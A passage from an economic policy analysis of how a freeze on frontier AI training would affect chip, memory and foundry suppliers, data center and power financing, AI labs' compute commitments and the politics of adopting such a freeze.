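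Kress also said the AI buildout had caused much of the scarcity. A freeze that cut chip orders would therefore lower the price of memory for phones and PCs as well as for accelerators. If a memory maker has sales of $100 and costs of $40, a 30% fall in prices with no change in volumes would halve its profit from $60 to $30.

Price falls of that size are common in this industry. In the 2023 slump, SK Hynix made an operating loss of 7.7 trillion won (about $6 billion), and Micron lost $5.8 billion in its 2023 fiscal year. Nvidia's purchase commitments offer the memory makers some protection this time. The commitments would protect profits if they fix prices, but if they fix only quantities, the memory makers would bear most of a price fall.

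SK Hynix is probably the most exposed of the three makers of high-bandwidth memory (HBM), because it relied on HBM earliest and most heavily. Samsung depends on it less because it also sells phones, televisions and screens. All three can use some of their HBM production lines to make ordinary memory, though the machines that stack memory chips have few other uses. If all three switched at once, they would push ordinary memory prices down faster.

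### Why the effect grows upstream

A foundry has to build capacity years before it can sell the chips made there. TSMC told investors in January 2026 that it would spend $52–56 billion on factories and equipment that year, up from $40.9 billion in 2025. Its chief executive, C.C. Wei, said a new factory takes two to three years to build, so the spending would add almost nothing to output in 2026 and was mainly meant to raise it in 2028 and 2029.

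That spending depends on a growth forecast. TSMC expected its revenue from AI accelerators to grow by a mid-to-high 50s percentage each year from 2024 to 2029, which would multiply it about ninefold. Suppose TSMC can make 100 AI chips a year and expects to need 155 the next year, so it builds capacity for 55 more. If a freeze reduces the forecast by 29%, to 110, it needs capacity for only 10 more. Its AI chip sales still grow 10%, but its spending on new AI chip capacity falls 82%.

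This is the same arithmetic that made chip orders fall by more than the share of compute released, applied one step further up the chain. If f is the fall in chip orders from plan and h is the planned growth in chip output:

fall in new capacity = f × (1 + h) ÷ h

| Fall in chip orders from plan | Output was to grow 30% | Output was to grow 55% | Output was to double |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 35% | 23% | 16% |
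| 29% | Building stops | 82% | 58% |
| 41% | Building stops | Building stops | 82% |

TSMC's total capital spending would fall by much less than 82%, because it also builds for phones, PCs and cars. AI accelerators made up a high-teens percentage of its 2025 revenue. At 55% growth, they would contribute about 10 percentage points, or a third, of the nearly 30% growth it forecast for 2026. If a third of its capital spending is for AI chips, cutting that part by 82% would reduce the total by 27%. Spending would drop from $54 billion, the midpoint of its forecast range, to about $39 billion, slightly less than in 2025.

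That estimate could be too low, because TSMC's definition of AI accelerators leaves out the network chips and ordinary processors that go into the same data centers. It could also be too high, because it assumes that TSMC would treat the lower forecast as lasting. A factory begun in 2027 will open in 2029 or later, so a six-month pause gives little reason to cancel it. TSMC could use many of its most advanced production lines for phone and PC processors instead, but its advanced packaging plants, which join processors to HBM, have fewer alternative customers.

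ASML, a Dutch company one step further up the supply chain, is the only maker of the extreme ultraviolet machines that print the smallest features on advanced chips. Customers buy these machines out of their capital spending, so a 27% cut at TSMC could mean a similar cut in its orders for new machines. But ASML ended 2025 with a backlog of €38.8 billion, about fourteen months of work at that year's sales of €32.7 billion. New orders would fall first, and if customers didn't cancel existing ones, revenue would follow a year or more later.

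### Networking suppliers

Serving uses the links between racks less heavily than training does, so networking suppliers' sales could fall by a larger percentage than total equipment spending. Suppose those links make up 10% of the cost of a training cluster and 5% of the cost of a serving cluster, and that training clusters for R&D account for a quarter of planned equipment spending. Cancelling those clusters would cut total equipment spending by 25% and spending on the links by 40%.

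The equipment that joins separate campuses into one training cluster is probably the most exposed. Nvidia sells all kinds of networking equipment, and its networking revenue grew 18% in the quarter to July, as fast as its data center business as a whole. Lost sales of cross-campus equipment would affect only one part of a much larger company. Arista Networks, which makes data center switches, is more specialized, and Microsoft and Meta provided about 35% of its revenue in 2024. But the switches they buy also carry ordinary cloud traffic, which a freeze wouldn't affect.

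### Three earlier shocks

#### The H20 rule

The closest precedent for a government suddenly stopping chip sales is from April 2025, when the US began requiring an export license for the H20, a chip Nvidia had designed for China to comply with earlier export limits. As a result, Nvidia took a $4.5 billion charge for inventory it couldn't sell and parts it had agreed to buy.

Nvidia reported operating profit of $21.6 billion on revenue of $44.1 billion that quarter. Without the charge, profit would have been $26.1 billion, so the rule reduced it by 17%. Nvidia also said it had been unable to ship another $2.5 billion of H20 chips and would lose about $8 billion of sales in the following quarter.

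Nvidia (2025) reported no H20 sales to customers in China in the next quarter, but its total revenue still rose 6% to $46.7 billion. It reversed $180 million of the charge after selling some of the chips in markets where they weren't restricted.

The lost Chinese sales didn't return when the US government relaxed the rule. According to VectorShift, which summarizes earnings calls, H20 sales in the quarter to October 2025 were only about $50 million, because of geopolitical problems and stronger Chinese competitors. In 2026 the US government granted licenses for a better chip, the H200, but the Chinese government restricted purchases, and Nvidia took another $0.4 billion charge.

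Like this episode, a training freeze would happen quickly and turn purchase commitments into losses, and chip orders might not fully recover when it ended. But the H20 rule closed one market for one product while customers elsewhere were short of chips, so Nvidia could sell them other products. A freeze would reduce demand in many countries at once. However, chips would still be legal to sell and useful for serving, whereas Nvidia had few other buyers for the H20.

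#### DeepSeek

Nvidia's shares fell 17% on January 27, 2025, erasing nearly $600 billion in market value, then the largest one-day loss for any company. The Chinese developer DeepSeek had released its R1 model a week earlier, and investors had noticed DeepSeek's claim that training the underlying model, V3, cost less than $6 million. That figure covered only the final training run, so investors were reacting in part to a number that included only a small share of R&D spending.

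Nvidia's revenue kept growing after the crash, from $39.3 billion in the quarter that ended the day before it to $44.1 billion in the next quarter and $46.7 billion in the one after that. By June, its shares had regained their pre-crash price.

Among other companies that day, Arista's shares fell 22%, Broadcom's 17%, TSMC's 13%, Micron's 12% and ASML's about 6%. Investors evidently thought networking was especially vulnerable to a fall in training, which fits the reasoning above. They didn't expect the damage to be greater further up the supply chain, perhaps because they trusted ASML's backlog and its other markets, or because they hadn't thought that far ahead in a single day.

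The DeepSeek shock resembles a freeze in that it made investors doubt how many chips labs would need for training. But DeepSeek also encouraged people to use more AI by giving everyone a cheap, capable new model, whereas a freeze would keep new frontier models off the market.

#### Cisco

The worst precedent is Cisco, the leading maker of internet equipment during the boom of the late 1990s. Parts were scarce, so Cisco promised to buy large quantities in advance. Then telecom companies ran out of money and stopped ordering. In the three months to April 2001, Cisco's revenue fell to $4.73 billion, from $6.75 billion the quarter before. It also took a $2.25 billion charge for excess inventory and purchase commitments, equal to nearly half of that quarter's sales.

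Nvidia now resembles Cisco in 2000 in several ways. Its $390 billion of commitments is more than three times its latest quarterly revenue. Its customers are competing for scarce equipment, so some may be ordering more than they need. It also helps finance some of its customers, as Cisco did by lending to its own. Kress rejects the charge of circular financing and argues that Nvidia could send the equipment to other customers if a lab failed.

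The main difference from 2001 is how much customers use what they buy. Telecom companies had laid far more optical fiber than their traffic could fill, while Nvidia says every cloud it supplies is using its chips fully. A freeze that gave customers an extra 8–15% of the world's compute would begin during a shortage. It would look more like 2001 if growth in use also dropped sharply, as in the severe scenario, or if duplicate orders had made the shortage look larger than it was.

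### Earnings and share prices

A freeze could have a small effect on a company's earnings this year but a large effect on its share price, because the share price reflects what investors think the company will earn over many years.

Suppose a chipmaker earned $10 a share this year. Investors expect it to earn $15 next year and $18.75 the year after, with earnings then growing 3% a year. If they want a 10% annual return, those expected earnings are worth about $257 a share today.

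Suppose a freeze holds next year's earnings at $10, a third below what investors had expected. If investors think the freeze will last only a year and that earnings will then return to plan, the shares lose less than 2% of their value. If they instead expect earnings to grow just 3% a year from that $10, the shares fall 44%, to $143.

Nvidia's share price implies similar expectations. The company spent $19.7 billion on 94 million of its shares between late April and late July, or about $210 each. That was roughly 24 times that quarter's annualized earnings per share, excluding gains on investments, and close to the 26 times in the example. If profits never grew, a buyer would need 24 years to earn back the price, so it makes sense only if investors expect profits to grow.

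Falling share prices could also reduce earnings. Nvidia held $99 billion of investments in other companies in July, including its stakes in frontier labs. Gains on its shareholdings, mostly unrealized, made up 17% of its pretax profit in the first half of the fiscal year. If a freeze reduced the value of the labs, some of those gains would turn into losses even before Nvidia lost any orders. Fortune (2026) reported in August that the company's financial support for its customers was already hurting its share price.

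Lower valuations would also make it harder for AI companies to raise money for chips. Kress said venture capital funds put more than $400 billion into AI in the first half of 2026, up from $265 billion in all of 2025, and that about 70% of this money goes to compute. Even startups that a freeze didn't cover might then buy fewer chips because their investors were more cautious.

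## What would happen to data centers, power projects and the debts behind them?

Most payments for data centers and power would continue through a training freeze. The labs have signed five- to twenty-year contracts, many of which require payment whether or not the chips are used. Anthropic could probably keep paying for several years even if its revenue stopped growing. The first losses would fall on half-built projects and on smaller companies that have borrowed against one lab's promise to pay.

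Epoch AI expects AI capital expenditure to approach an annual rate of $1 trillion in 2026, almost 1% of world output. A typical one-gigawatt AI data center costs about $38 billion to build and equip. OpenAI had 0.2 gigawatts of capacity at the end of 2023, 0.6 a year later and 1.9 at the end of 2025, and it forecasts a "low double-digit" figure for 2027. If that means 12 gigawatts, the 10.1 gigawatts added after 2025 would cost roughly $384 billion. Parekh reports that Anthropic plans to grow from 1.4 gigawatts in 2025 to 5 in 2026, 9.5 in 2027 and more than 15 in 2028.

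The labs pay for little of this up front. Anthropic spent only $482 million on property and equipment in the first half of 2026, according to *Anthropic's IPO Filing Puts $482 Million of Capex Next to $321.4 Billion* (Global Data Center Hub, 2026). By the end of June it had signed $321.4 billion of leases that hadn't started. Landlords, cloud companies and chip-leasing companies borrow the money, and their lenders rely on the labs' promises to pay.

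### What Anthropic has promised to pay

Published totals for Anthropic's commitments range from $542 billion to $901 billion. They differ mostly because they date from different weeks and include different kinds of contract. Forlini started with $417 billion of signed deals and added an estimated $125–150 billion of Google chips for 2028 to 2031, for a total of $542–567 billion. Her article dates the signed deals to the end of 2025, which can't be right, because Anthropic's purchase commitments and leases that hadn't yet started came to at most $105 billion then.

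The $750 billion figure comes from press reports of an earlier draft of the prospectus. Parekh breaks it down into about $450 billion for cloud computing, more than $160 billion for leasing Google's chips through Broadcom, and up to $150 billion for deals still under negotiation.

Anthropic has since published its own total of $900.9 billion, which EconoTimes' *Anthropic’s $900.9 Billion Compute Commitments Stretch to 2045* (2026) takes from the November 10 amendment. The November 2 amendment had put it at $895.4 billion. The total covers purchase commitments and leases, including those signed after September. It probably excludes the $125–150 billion of Google chips, since Anthropic leaves that estimate out of its table of obligations. Adding the chips would bring the total above $1 trillion.

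About $70.7 billion falls due in the twelve months after September 2026 and $451.6 billion by the end of 2030. Nearly all the rest falls due between 2031 and 2045.

Anthropic could escape some of these contracts but not the biggest. *Anthropic's IPO filing locks in $276B for three clouds* (Sean, 2026) lists the minimums Anthropic must pay Google, Amazon and Microsoft. If Anthropic buys less than the minimum from Google or Amazon, it pays the difference.

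| Supplier | Amount | How Anthropic could leave |
|---|---|---|
| Google | At least $121.3bn | If Google breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Amazon | At least $110.0bn | If Amazon breaches the contract and doesn't fix it |
| Microsoft | At least $44.9bn | The same, or for any block of capacity Microsoft hasn't delivered |
| SpaceX | Up to $120.5bn | 90 days' notice, from early 2027 |
| Nscale | Up to $44.6bn | If Nscale can't find financing |
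| Lambda | $34.9bn | Already possible, because Lambda missed a deadline for leasing a site |

Nscale and Lambda are neoclouds, smaller cloud companies that mainly rent out AI chips. The technology analyst Patience describes the weaknesses in both contracts. *Anthropic, Amended* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) reports that Anthropic says $213.8 billion of its commitments across all suppliers are conditional or come with termination rights it could use. Only $4.3 billion of that falls due by September 2027.

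Anthropic's payments to SpaceX, at about $3.1 billion a month, would be an obvious place to cut. Cape Fear Advisors calculate that Anthropic could exit the first agreement by early April 2027 and the second by the end of May. They assume Anthropic would drop these agreements first, since it has said it will replace expensive short-term compute as its own long-term capacity arrives.

A supplier that stopped building because of a freeze could lose its contract. Anthropic can cancel any Microsoft capacity that arrives late, so Microsoft would have a reason to finish a site even if its main tenant no longer needed it for research.

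### Could Anthropic keep paying?

Anthropic's customers can leave their contracts much more easily than Anthropic can leave its own. Kahn reports that many of the customers' contracts let them cut usage or quit with little or no notice. In June, Anthropic had about $10.8 billion of future revenue under contract, less than two months of sales at the third quarter's pace. Two customers supplied about a fifth of its revenue in the first half of the year.

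Anthropic held $131.9 billion of cash and short-term investments at the end of September and raised about $81 billion more when it listed its shares in November. If a freeze kept its revenue at the third quarter's rate, it would take in $68 billion a year. Its costs other than compute were running at about $23 billion a year, excluding a noncash charge for donations.

| Period | Revenue | Compute commitments | Other costs | Shortfall |
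|---|---|---|---|---|
| Year to September 2027 | $68bn | $71bn | $23bn | $26bn |
| Each year after that, to the end of 2030 | $68bn | $117bn | $23bn | $72bn |

Anthropic's $213 billion would last until sometime in 2030. Ending the SpaceX agreements and dropping conditional contracts would make it last longer. The estimate is also pessimistic about revenue, because a freeze on R&D would give Anthropic more capacity to sell while customers are still hitting usage limits. But it assumes that prices hold up, even though competitors would also be using their research chips to serve customers.

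Amodei has said that Anthropic plans its compute purchases around a scenario near the 10th percentile of its growth forecasts. Because the company grew fourteenfold in a year, even that scenario probably includes some growth, so flat revenue would be worse than what Anthropic planned for.

### OpenAI, Oracle and the smaller cloud companies

OpenAI has promised to spend a similar amount, with less revenue. AIStockWire's *OpenAI and Anthropic Account for 89% of $1.57 Trillion* (2026) counts $730.4 billion of signed OpenAI contracts. About $300 billion is for Oracle and $250 billion for Microsoft, and most of the rest is for Amazon. It puts Anthropic's contracts at $671.5 billion, less than the figure in the prospectus, presumably because it adds up individual contracts and misses some of the leases. It lists $441.7 billion of that as non-cancelable. Most of OpenAI's contracts have no public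 cancellation terms, so outsiders don't know how much OpenAI could cancel.

The Oracle contract runs for five years, according to *Oracle (NYSE: ORCL) Moves To Silence Funding Doubts* (Scott, 2026). It averages $60 billion a year, more than OpenAI's annualized revenue of about $50 billion at the end of September. OpenAI can pay only if it grows quickly or keeps raising money, and a freeze could make both harder.

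Oracle says it has the money for its side of the OpenAI contract and that any media reports to the contrary are wrong (Dina, 2026, *Oracle says its OpenAI contract is fully funded after its $20bn raise*). The money comes from new stock, bonds and supplier financing, according to EconoTimes' *Oracle Says It Has Funding Secured for OpenAI Infrastructure Contract* (2026). Oracle can therefore build the data centers, but it will owe its bondholders even if OpenAI can't pay for them.

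*Adding It Up* (Cape Fear Advisors, 2026) compares the labs' commitments with the yearly revenue of the companies that must deliver the capacity. The ratio is 9.9 for Oracle, 2,057 for the energy developer SB Energy and 3,133 for Nscale. If OpenAI stopped paying, Oracle would still have a large software business. Nscale has almost no other revenue to repay a loan with.

Investors already treat these companies as riskier than chipmakers. On October 8 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI's revenue was well below the $70 billion that had been circulating. CoreWeave's shares fell 8% that day, Oracle's 6%, AMD's and Broadcom's 5% and Nvidia's 3%. That news concerned revenue rather than training, but if a freeze made investors doubt the labs, the same companies' shares would probably fall in a similar order.

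CoreWeave's unsecured bonds yield about 15%, according to Patience. If a safe bond pays 4% and lenders would recover 40% of their money in a default, that yield would compensate for a yearly default risk of:

(15% − 4%) ÷ (1 − 40%) ≈ 18%

The true risk is probably lower, because investors also demand extra return for uncertainty and for bonds that are hard to sell. But a company that must pay 15% to borrow would struggle to refinance its debts during a freeze, even if its existing customers kept paying.

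Epoch AI found that capital spending at the largest technology companies, Microsoft, Amazon, Alphabet, Meta and Oracle, was on track to exceed the cash from their operations in the third quarter of 2026. Canceling future projects would ease that strain for the first four, because their other businesses bring in plenty of cash. Oracle has much less to fall back on.

### Would a ban on training excuse payment?

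A training ban probably wouldn't let a lab use a force majeure clause to get out of its payments. These clauses excuse a party when an event outside its control, such as a war or a government order, prevents it from performing. A training ban wouldn't prevent a lab from paying its bills, and commercial contracts often say that force majeure doesn't excuse payment at all.

US courts considered similar arguments during the pandemic. In 2020 Illinois banned indoor dining but allowed takeout, and a bankruptcy court excused Hitz Restaurant Group from roughly three-quarters of its rent because the dining area was unusable. The lease had a broad clause covering government orders. In 2021 a federal court in New York ruled that Gap still owed rent on a Manhattan store it had closed. A lab's position under a training ban would be closer to Gap's, since the lab could switch most of its research chips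 to serving customers within weeks.

Long-term power and infrastructure contracts also often have change-of-law clauses, which determine who pays when a new law raises costs. Some let the parties renegotiate or leave. Sean's list of ways Anthropic could leave its three big cloud deals doesn't include a change of law, though the full contracts could contain other terms.

An order to switch off the chips, however, would prevent the cloud company from delivering the capacity. Its customer would then have a much better argument for not paying, but the cloud company would still owe its lenders.

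A lab that couldn't pay could file for bankruptcy and reject its contracts. For leases on buildings, US law generally limits the landlord's claim to a year's rent or 15% of the remaining term, whichever is greater, up to a maximum of three years' rent. A landlord with ten years left on a lease could claim only about a year and a half of rent, and might collect only part of that. Lenders who finance a building for a young AI company therefore have good reason to ask for a guarantee from a wealthier party.

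### How much new capacity would the labs need?

OpenAI and Anthropic plan to have about 21.5 gigawatts between them at the end of 2027, roughly double the 10–12 gigawatts that outside forecasters expect at the end of 2026. If R&D would have taken 60% of the 2027 total, serving customers would take only 8.6 gigawatts. Serving them with the less efficient chips installed by the end of 2026 would take somewhat more power, but probably not much more than the labs will have by then.

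A full R&D freeze at the start of 2027 could therefore leave the two labs with enough capacity for the whole year, if customers' use grew no faster than the labs had planned. The labs would still receive new sites under their contracts, and would have to find more customers, rent the surplus to other companies if the contracts allow it, or pay for idle buildings. The effect on construction worldwide would be smaller, because most other users of AI chips would keep growing.

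### Power projects at three stages

#### Operating sites

Operators would have little reason to switch off sites already running. An H100 and its share of the server and cooling use about 1.5 kilowatts, which costs 10 or 11 cents an hour at 7 cents per kilowatt-hour. The chip rents for $2.74 an hour, so rents could fall by 90% and still cover the electricity. Power use might drop a little, since chips are less busy serving models than training them.

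A site that cut its power use might still have to keep paying for its connection. Utilities build lines and substations for large customers and recover the cost over decades, so if a customer leaves early, other customers' bills can rise. To prevent that, Ohio's regulator approved a tariff in 2025 that requires new large data centers served by the utility AEP Ohio to pay for at least 85% of the capacity they reserved, for up to twelve years, even if they use less. A campus that reserved 500 megawatts and used 300 would pay for 425. The tariff also includes an exit fee for customers who cancel.

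#### Projects under construction

A project is cheapest to stop before the chips arrive. Debt for the buildings at five of Anthropic's planned sites is about $10.6 billion per gigawatt, while debt for the chips is as much as $34.5 billion per gigawatt. Anthropic secures buildings early and commits to most of the chips later, so in a freeze it could finish a building, leave it partly empty and wait. It would still owe the rent, but the chip order would disappear.

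Some projects are already in trouble. Parekh writes that developers or local authorities have delayed, withdrawn or blocked at least 47 large US data center projects this year, and that the research firm Bernstein considers only about 35% of the planned pipeline credible. Cipher, a former bitcoin miner, agreed to cover the first $359 million of cost overruns on a Texas site for Anthropic's partner Fluidstack. A freeze would give lenders another reason to pull out of the weakest projects, some of which would have failed anyway.

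#### Projects waiting for a grid connection

Developers can usually abandon a connection request and lose only their deposits and the cost of the utility's studies. Many requests were never likely to become data centers, because developers often ask several utilities to power the same project. After Ohio approved its tariff, AEP Ohio's list of proposed data centers shrank from about 30 gigawatts to 13. A freeze would probably shrink such lists again, but much of the capacity removed would be for projects that were unlikely to be built anyway.

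### Power plants and long contracts

Power plants take longer to pay off than chips. Anthropic's chip leases through Broadcom last five years, but Global Data Center Hub reports that some of Anthropic's power and data center agreements last 20, with payments that rise every year. These agreements include take-or-pay terms, which require payment even for capacity Anthropic doesn't use, and make Anthropic cover fuel costs with no upper limit. Some planned sites will have their own gas-fired plants.

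Gas plants that supply only one campus would be among the hardest assets to reuse if the lab stopped paying. A plant with a grid connection can sell its electricity to other customers, but these plants would first need a connection, which can take years. Anthropic has also guaranteed up to $500 million of one landlord's power contract.

| Project | Could the buyer cancel? | Who would lose money |
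|---|---|---|
| Grid connection request | Usually, for deposits and fees | Developer |
| Gas turbine reservation | Yes, but it loses its payment | Developer or utility |
| Gas plant at a lab's own campus | Rarely, under 20-year take-or-pay terms | The lab, or its lenders and landlord if it can't pay |
| Nuclear restart for a large cloud company | Not without breaking the contract | Microsoft or Google |

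A long queue of orders protects turbine makers. GE Vernova ended 2025 with about 80 gigawatts of turbine orders and paid reservations, roughly four years of output. If an AI developer dropped out, a utility further back in the queue could take its place. But a severe training freeze could shorten the queue enough to lower prices. Something like this happened after US power companies ordered too many turbines around 2000. GE collected termination fees, but its sales still dropped steeply.

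Nuclear restarts look safer because they are backed by power purchase agreements, in which a customer promises to buy a plant's electricity for many years, often at a fixed price. Microsoft signed a 20-year agreement to bring back an 835-megawatt reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania, and Google signed a 25-year agreement for the 615-megawatt Duane Arnold plant in Iowa. Both companies could use the power for work other than training and sell what they didn't need.

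They could still lose money by reselling the power for less than they agreed to pay. A reactor of that size, running 90% of the time, produces about 6.6 million megawatt-hours a year. If Microsoft had agreed to pay $100 per megawatt-hour and could resell the power for only $50, it would lose about $330 million a year, which it could afford. Palisades in Michigan, another restart, has agreements to sell its power to electric cooperatives, so a training freeze would hardly affect it.

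### Remote campuses and sites near users

A remote campus can serve users with little added delay, as the earlier comparison of training and serving hardware showed. Finding another tenant is harder, because only a handful of companies could rent a whole gigawatt, and in a freeze most would have spare capacity of their own.

Smaller sites in cities suit a wider range of tenants. In 2025, Bisnow's *Nvidia Earnings Show Strong But Shifting Data Center Demand* described a plan, reportedly Meta's, for twenty 10-megawatt inference sites in major US markets. If a tenant left one of these sites, an ordinary cloud company or a bank could take the space. But the twenty sites would total only 200 megawatts, a small fraction of the capacity of one big training campus, so they couldn't absorb much of the labs' demand.

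Remote sites have cheaper land and often cheaper power, which suits coding agents and other long jobs. But an unfinished remote campus with one tenant and its own gas plant would be in the worst position. A finished campus with a grid connection and a guarantee from Google could keep earning money for years.

### What electricity forecasts assume

The main public forecasts don't depend on an explicit split between training and inference. In April 2025 the International Energy Agency projected that data centers would use about 945 terawatt-hours of electricity in 2030, up from 415 in 2024. It modeled demand by type of equipment rather than by use, and attributed almost half of the increase to servers with AI accelerators.

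Half of the increase is about 265 terawatt-hours. If frontier R&D would have used a quarter of that, a freeze that stopped it would cut the forecast total for 2030 by roughly 66 terawatt-hours, or 7%. Savings on cooling would add a little. The cut would be smaller if customers used some of the released chips, and larger if AI has grown faster than the agency expected in early 2025, which seems likely. The agency's scenarios for 2035 ranged from about 700 to 1,700 terawatt-hours, so the uncertainty in the forecast was already far larger than the effect of removing frontier R&D.

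US grid operators forecast demand mostly from what utilities and developers say they will need. PJM, which runs the grid from New Jersey to Illinois, projected in 2025 that peak demand would rise by 32 gigawatts between 2024 and 2030, with data centers responsible for about 30 of them. In its adjusted forecast that year, Texas's grid operator, ERCOT, counted only about half of the power that data center developers had requested, because past projects had used less than their developers requested. Neither method distinguishes sites that will train models from sites that will serve users. A freeze would show up in these forecasts only after developers canceled their requests, perhaps a year or more later. Until then, utilities would keep planning power plants and lines for the old forecasts.

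### One campus through a freeze

Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) describes five sites, including Lake Mariner in western New York, where the developer TeraWulf is building halls with room for 378 megawatts of computing equipment. TeraWulf's project companies borrowed $3.2 billion at 7.75% interest. Fluidstack will rent the halls for ten years and supply the capacity to Anthropic, which will lease Google's TPUs for the halls. If Fluidstack stops paying, Google can either cover the missed rent and take over the lease, or make a termination payment that goes toward the debt.

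When TeraWulf announced the leases in 2025, it said the rent would total about $6.7 billion over ten years. The chip figure below is an estimate based on roughly $11 billion of Anthropic's TPU financing being allocated to the site and repaid over five years at 6% interest. The electricity price of $50 per megawatt-hour is also an estimate.

| Yearly cost at full capacity | Amount | Share |
|---|---|---|
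| Chips | $2.6bn | 75% |
| Rent | $0.7bn | 19% |
| Electricity | $0.2bn | 6% |
| Total | $3.5bn | 100% |

Suppose all the halls are open, Anthropic uses 60% of the site for R&D and 40% for customers, and a freeze stops all the R&D. At first, Anthropic would still owe the full $3.5 billion a year, less any savings on electricity. At the first-half rate of $6.80 in revenue for every dollar spent on serving, the customer share of the site would bring in about $9.5 billion a year. That would cover the bill for the whole site unless prices fell by more than about 63%.

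This doesn't make Anthropic profitable, because it also has to pay its staff and cover idle chips elsewhere from the same revenue. But it shows why the lenders at Lake Mariner could probably get through the first year without trouble. Over the following weeks, Anthropic would move most of the idle chips to serving and either earn more or charge less.

The greater difficulty comes five years later, when the chip leases end but the building lease has five years left. If models have stopped improving and older chips elsewhere are enough for its customers, Anthropic may not want to refill the halls. It would still owe Fluidstack for the space, which costs around $0.7 billion a year in rent alone. Fluidstack would be unlikely to use its two options to extend the lease by five years each.

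The lenders would be more exposed if a freeze came before Fluidstack's leases began, because Google's guarantee for each building starts only when the lease on it does. Until then, the lenders depend on TeraWulf's promise to finish the work. If a freeze frightened investors and TeraWulf ran short of money, the lenders could be left with half-built buildings and no tenant paying rent.

#### If Anthropic stopped paying

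A default would affect the chips as well as the building. Investors have committed $34.5 billion to buy TPUs for Anthropic, including the ones for Lake Mariner, and will release the money in about 16 stages as the racks arrive. Broadcom supports the $30 billion that will be repaid first. Lenders of the remaining $4.5 billion, which lacks that support, get 8.5% interest, compared with 5.75% for most of the supported debt.

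If Anthropic defaulted, Broadcom could take over the lease or have the racks sold. The table shows who would lose money if the full amount were still outstanding.

| Racks sell for | Broadcom pays | Unsupported lenders lose | Supported lenders lose |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% of the debt | Nothing | $3.4bn | Nothing |
| 75% | $4.1bn | $4.5bn | Nothing |
| 50% | $12.8bn | $4.5bn | Nothing |
| Nothing | $29.0bn | $4.5bn | $1.0bn |

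A full R&D freeze could lower chip rents by about a quarter, by the earlier estimate. If the racks lost the same share of their value, the unsupported lenders would lose everything and Broadcom would pay about $4 billion. By the time of a default, Anthropic would have repaid some of the debt, but the racks would also be older.

Epoch AI notes that Broadcom and its investment partners want to use the same structure for more than 20 gigawatts of equipment through 2028. At the first deal's price, that could mean up to $690 billion of debt. If a freeze began in early 2027, investors would not yet have lent most of that money. They could refuse new deals or charge much more for them, and projects still without financing would stop first.

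## Does the shift to inference make a freeze easier to adopt and keep?

The shift to inference probably makes a freeze easier to adopt, because labs could keep selling their existing models while research stopped. It helps much less with keeping a freeze, because companies would continue to buy chips to serve their customers, and each new chip would add to what a lab or a country could gain by breaking the rules.

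### The case that a freeze is affordable

If most AI chips serve existing models, a training freeze would leave most revenue, services and jobs in place, so fewer people would have a reason to fight it. AI Futures Project relies on part of this argument when it proposes that labs reserve 70–100% of their compute for outside customers, which would let them keep earning money while research slowed or stopped. The argument also assumes that sales of existing models would hold up and that companies with steady sales wouldn't oppose a freeze.

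Most AI chips worldwide probably serve existing models, though nobody has measured how much training happens outside the frontier labs. Inside those labs, R&D takes 50–70% of compute. But the political argument depends more on revenue, and labs earn nearly all of theirs from finished models. Anthropic took in $16.3 billion in the first half of 2026, while only about 27% of its compute spending went to serving models.

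A lab that uses much of its computing capacity for research could sell some of that capacity to customers during a freeze. If a rule raised the share of its chips serving customers from 40% to 70%, the lab would have 75% more capacity to sell. If customers bought all of it, prices could fall by 43% before the lab's revenue dropped.

Whether sales would hold up depends on who else has to stop. AI Futures Project puts the US lead over China at four to eight months, but estimates that China would need about a year to catch up if US labs halted, because Chinese developers learn so much from American models and methods. Customers could then buy equally good models from China, and later better ones. A lab that had to stop alone would lose customers much sooner. In Mowshowitz's reading of Anthropic's prospectus, the company must use AI to build better AI or lose to its rivals. That gives Anthropic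 a strong reason not to stop alone, but a weaker reason to resist a freeze on every lab.

Most jobs would survive a freeze too, including running data centers and building products on existing models. Jobs in construction and at chip-equipment makers would be less secure. The assumption that companies with steady sales would accept a freeze is the weakest of the three, because companies and investors also fight for the growth they expect.

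### Investors pay for growth

A scare in July 2026 gave some idea of who would gain and lose. On July 1, Bloomberg reported that Meta planned to sell computing capacity and access to AI models to outside customers. According to the Chinese-language report *扎克伯格承认：Meta AI智能体研发不及预期* (凤凰网, 2026), Meta's shares rose 8.8% that day, while the Philadelphia Semiconductor Index fell 6.3% and then 5.4% the next day. Meta's shares fell 4.9% on the second day, as analysts asked whether it had chips to spare and whether selling capacity would hold back its own models.

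A freeze on R&D would put far more spare capacity on the market than Meta could. The owners of that capacity might do well, but in the middle scenario chipmakers' orders would fall by roughly 29% in the first year, which would give Nvidia a strong reason to lobby against a freeze. The benefits of cheaper tokens would be spread over millions of customers, few of whom would lobby for one.

Share prices would fall as soon as a freeze looked likely, so investors would probably resist hardest before it took effect. But they might not be able to stop a lab from supporting it. Mowshowitz points out that Anthropic's founders hold a special class of shares that lets them largely run the company, so unhappy shareholders could sell but would struggle to overrule them.

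A freeze would also hurt customers by making them wait longer for better models. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) models a regulator who can take compute for safety research from customers or from capabilities research. If better models would be valuable enough, customers lose less when the regulator takes some of their compute now than when it delays those models. In one case, Gan assumes a 75% chance of catastrophe at full speed. Taking safety compute only from customers lowers that to 51%, within one percentage point of the best rule tested that also cuts capabilities research. These percentages depend on the model's assumptions, but the model suggests that the policy customers notice least this year may harm them more overall than an alternative would.

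### The easiest measures buy the least time

Measures that barely disrupt a lab's business also seem to do little to slow AI. The estimates below come from researchers at the AI Futures Project, who favor slowing AI down and call their forecasts highly uncertain.

| Measure | Main effect on the lab | Estimated delay to dangerous or transformative AI |
|---|---|---|
| Delay one pretraining run by six weeks | Research continues | 2–3 days |
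| Wait 14 days before using each new model for research | Researchers use older models | 2–4 weeks |
| Wait 60–90 days | The same, for longer | 2–5 months |
| Limit capabilities research to 15% of compute from January 2027 | Many chips move to customers and safety work | About a year |

The estimate for the six-week delay that Anthropic announced in November comes from Lifland's *Reacting to Dario’s “We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2”* (2026). The estimates for waiting periods assume that labs would apply these periods to every new model from now on. Dean and Larsen, who propose the 15% limit, think a year's delay most likely wouldn't be enough to prevent an AI takeover. They would use the year to set up a longer-lasting agreement.

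If these estimates are roughly right, a narrow freeze is easy to accept mainly because it changes so little. Labs' ability to sell freed compute for inference matters more under a broad limit on R&D, which would otherwise be very expensive for them.

### Where companies and governments stand

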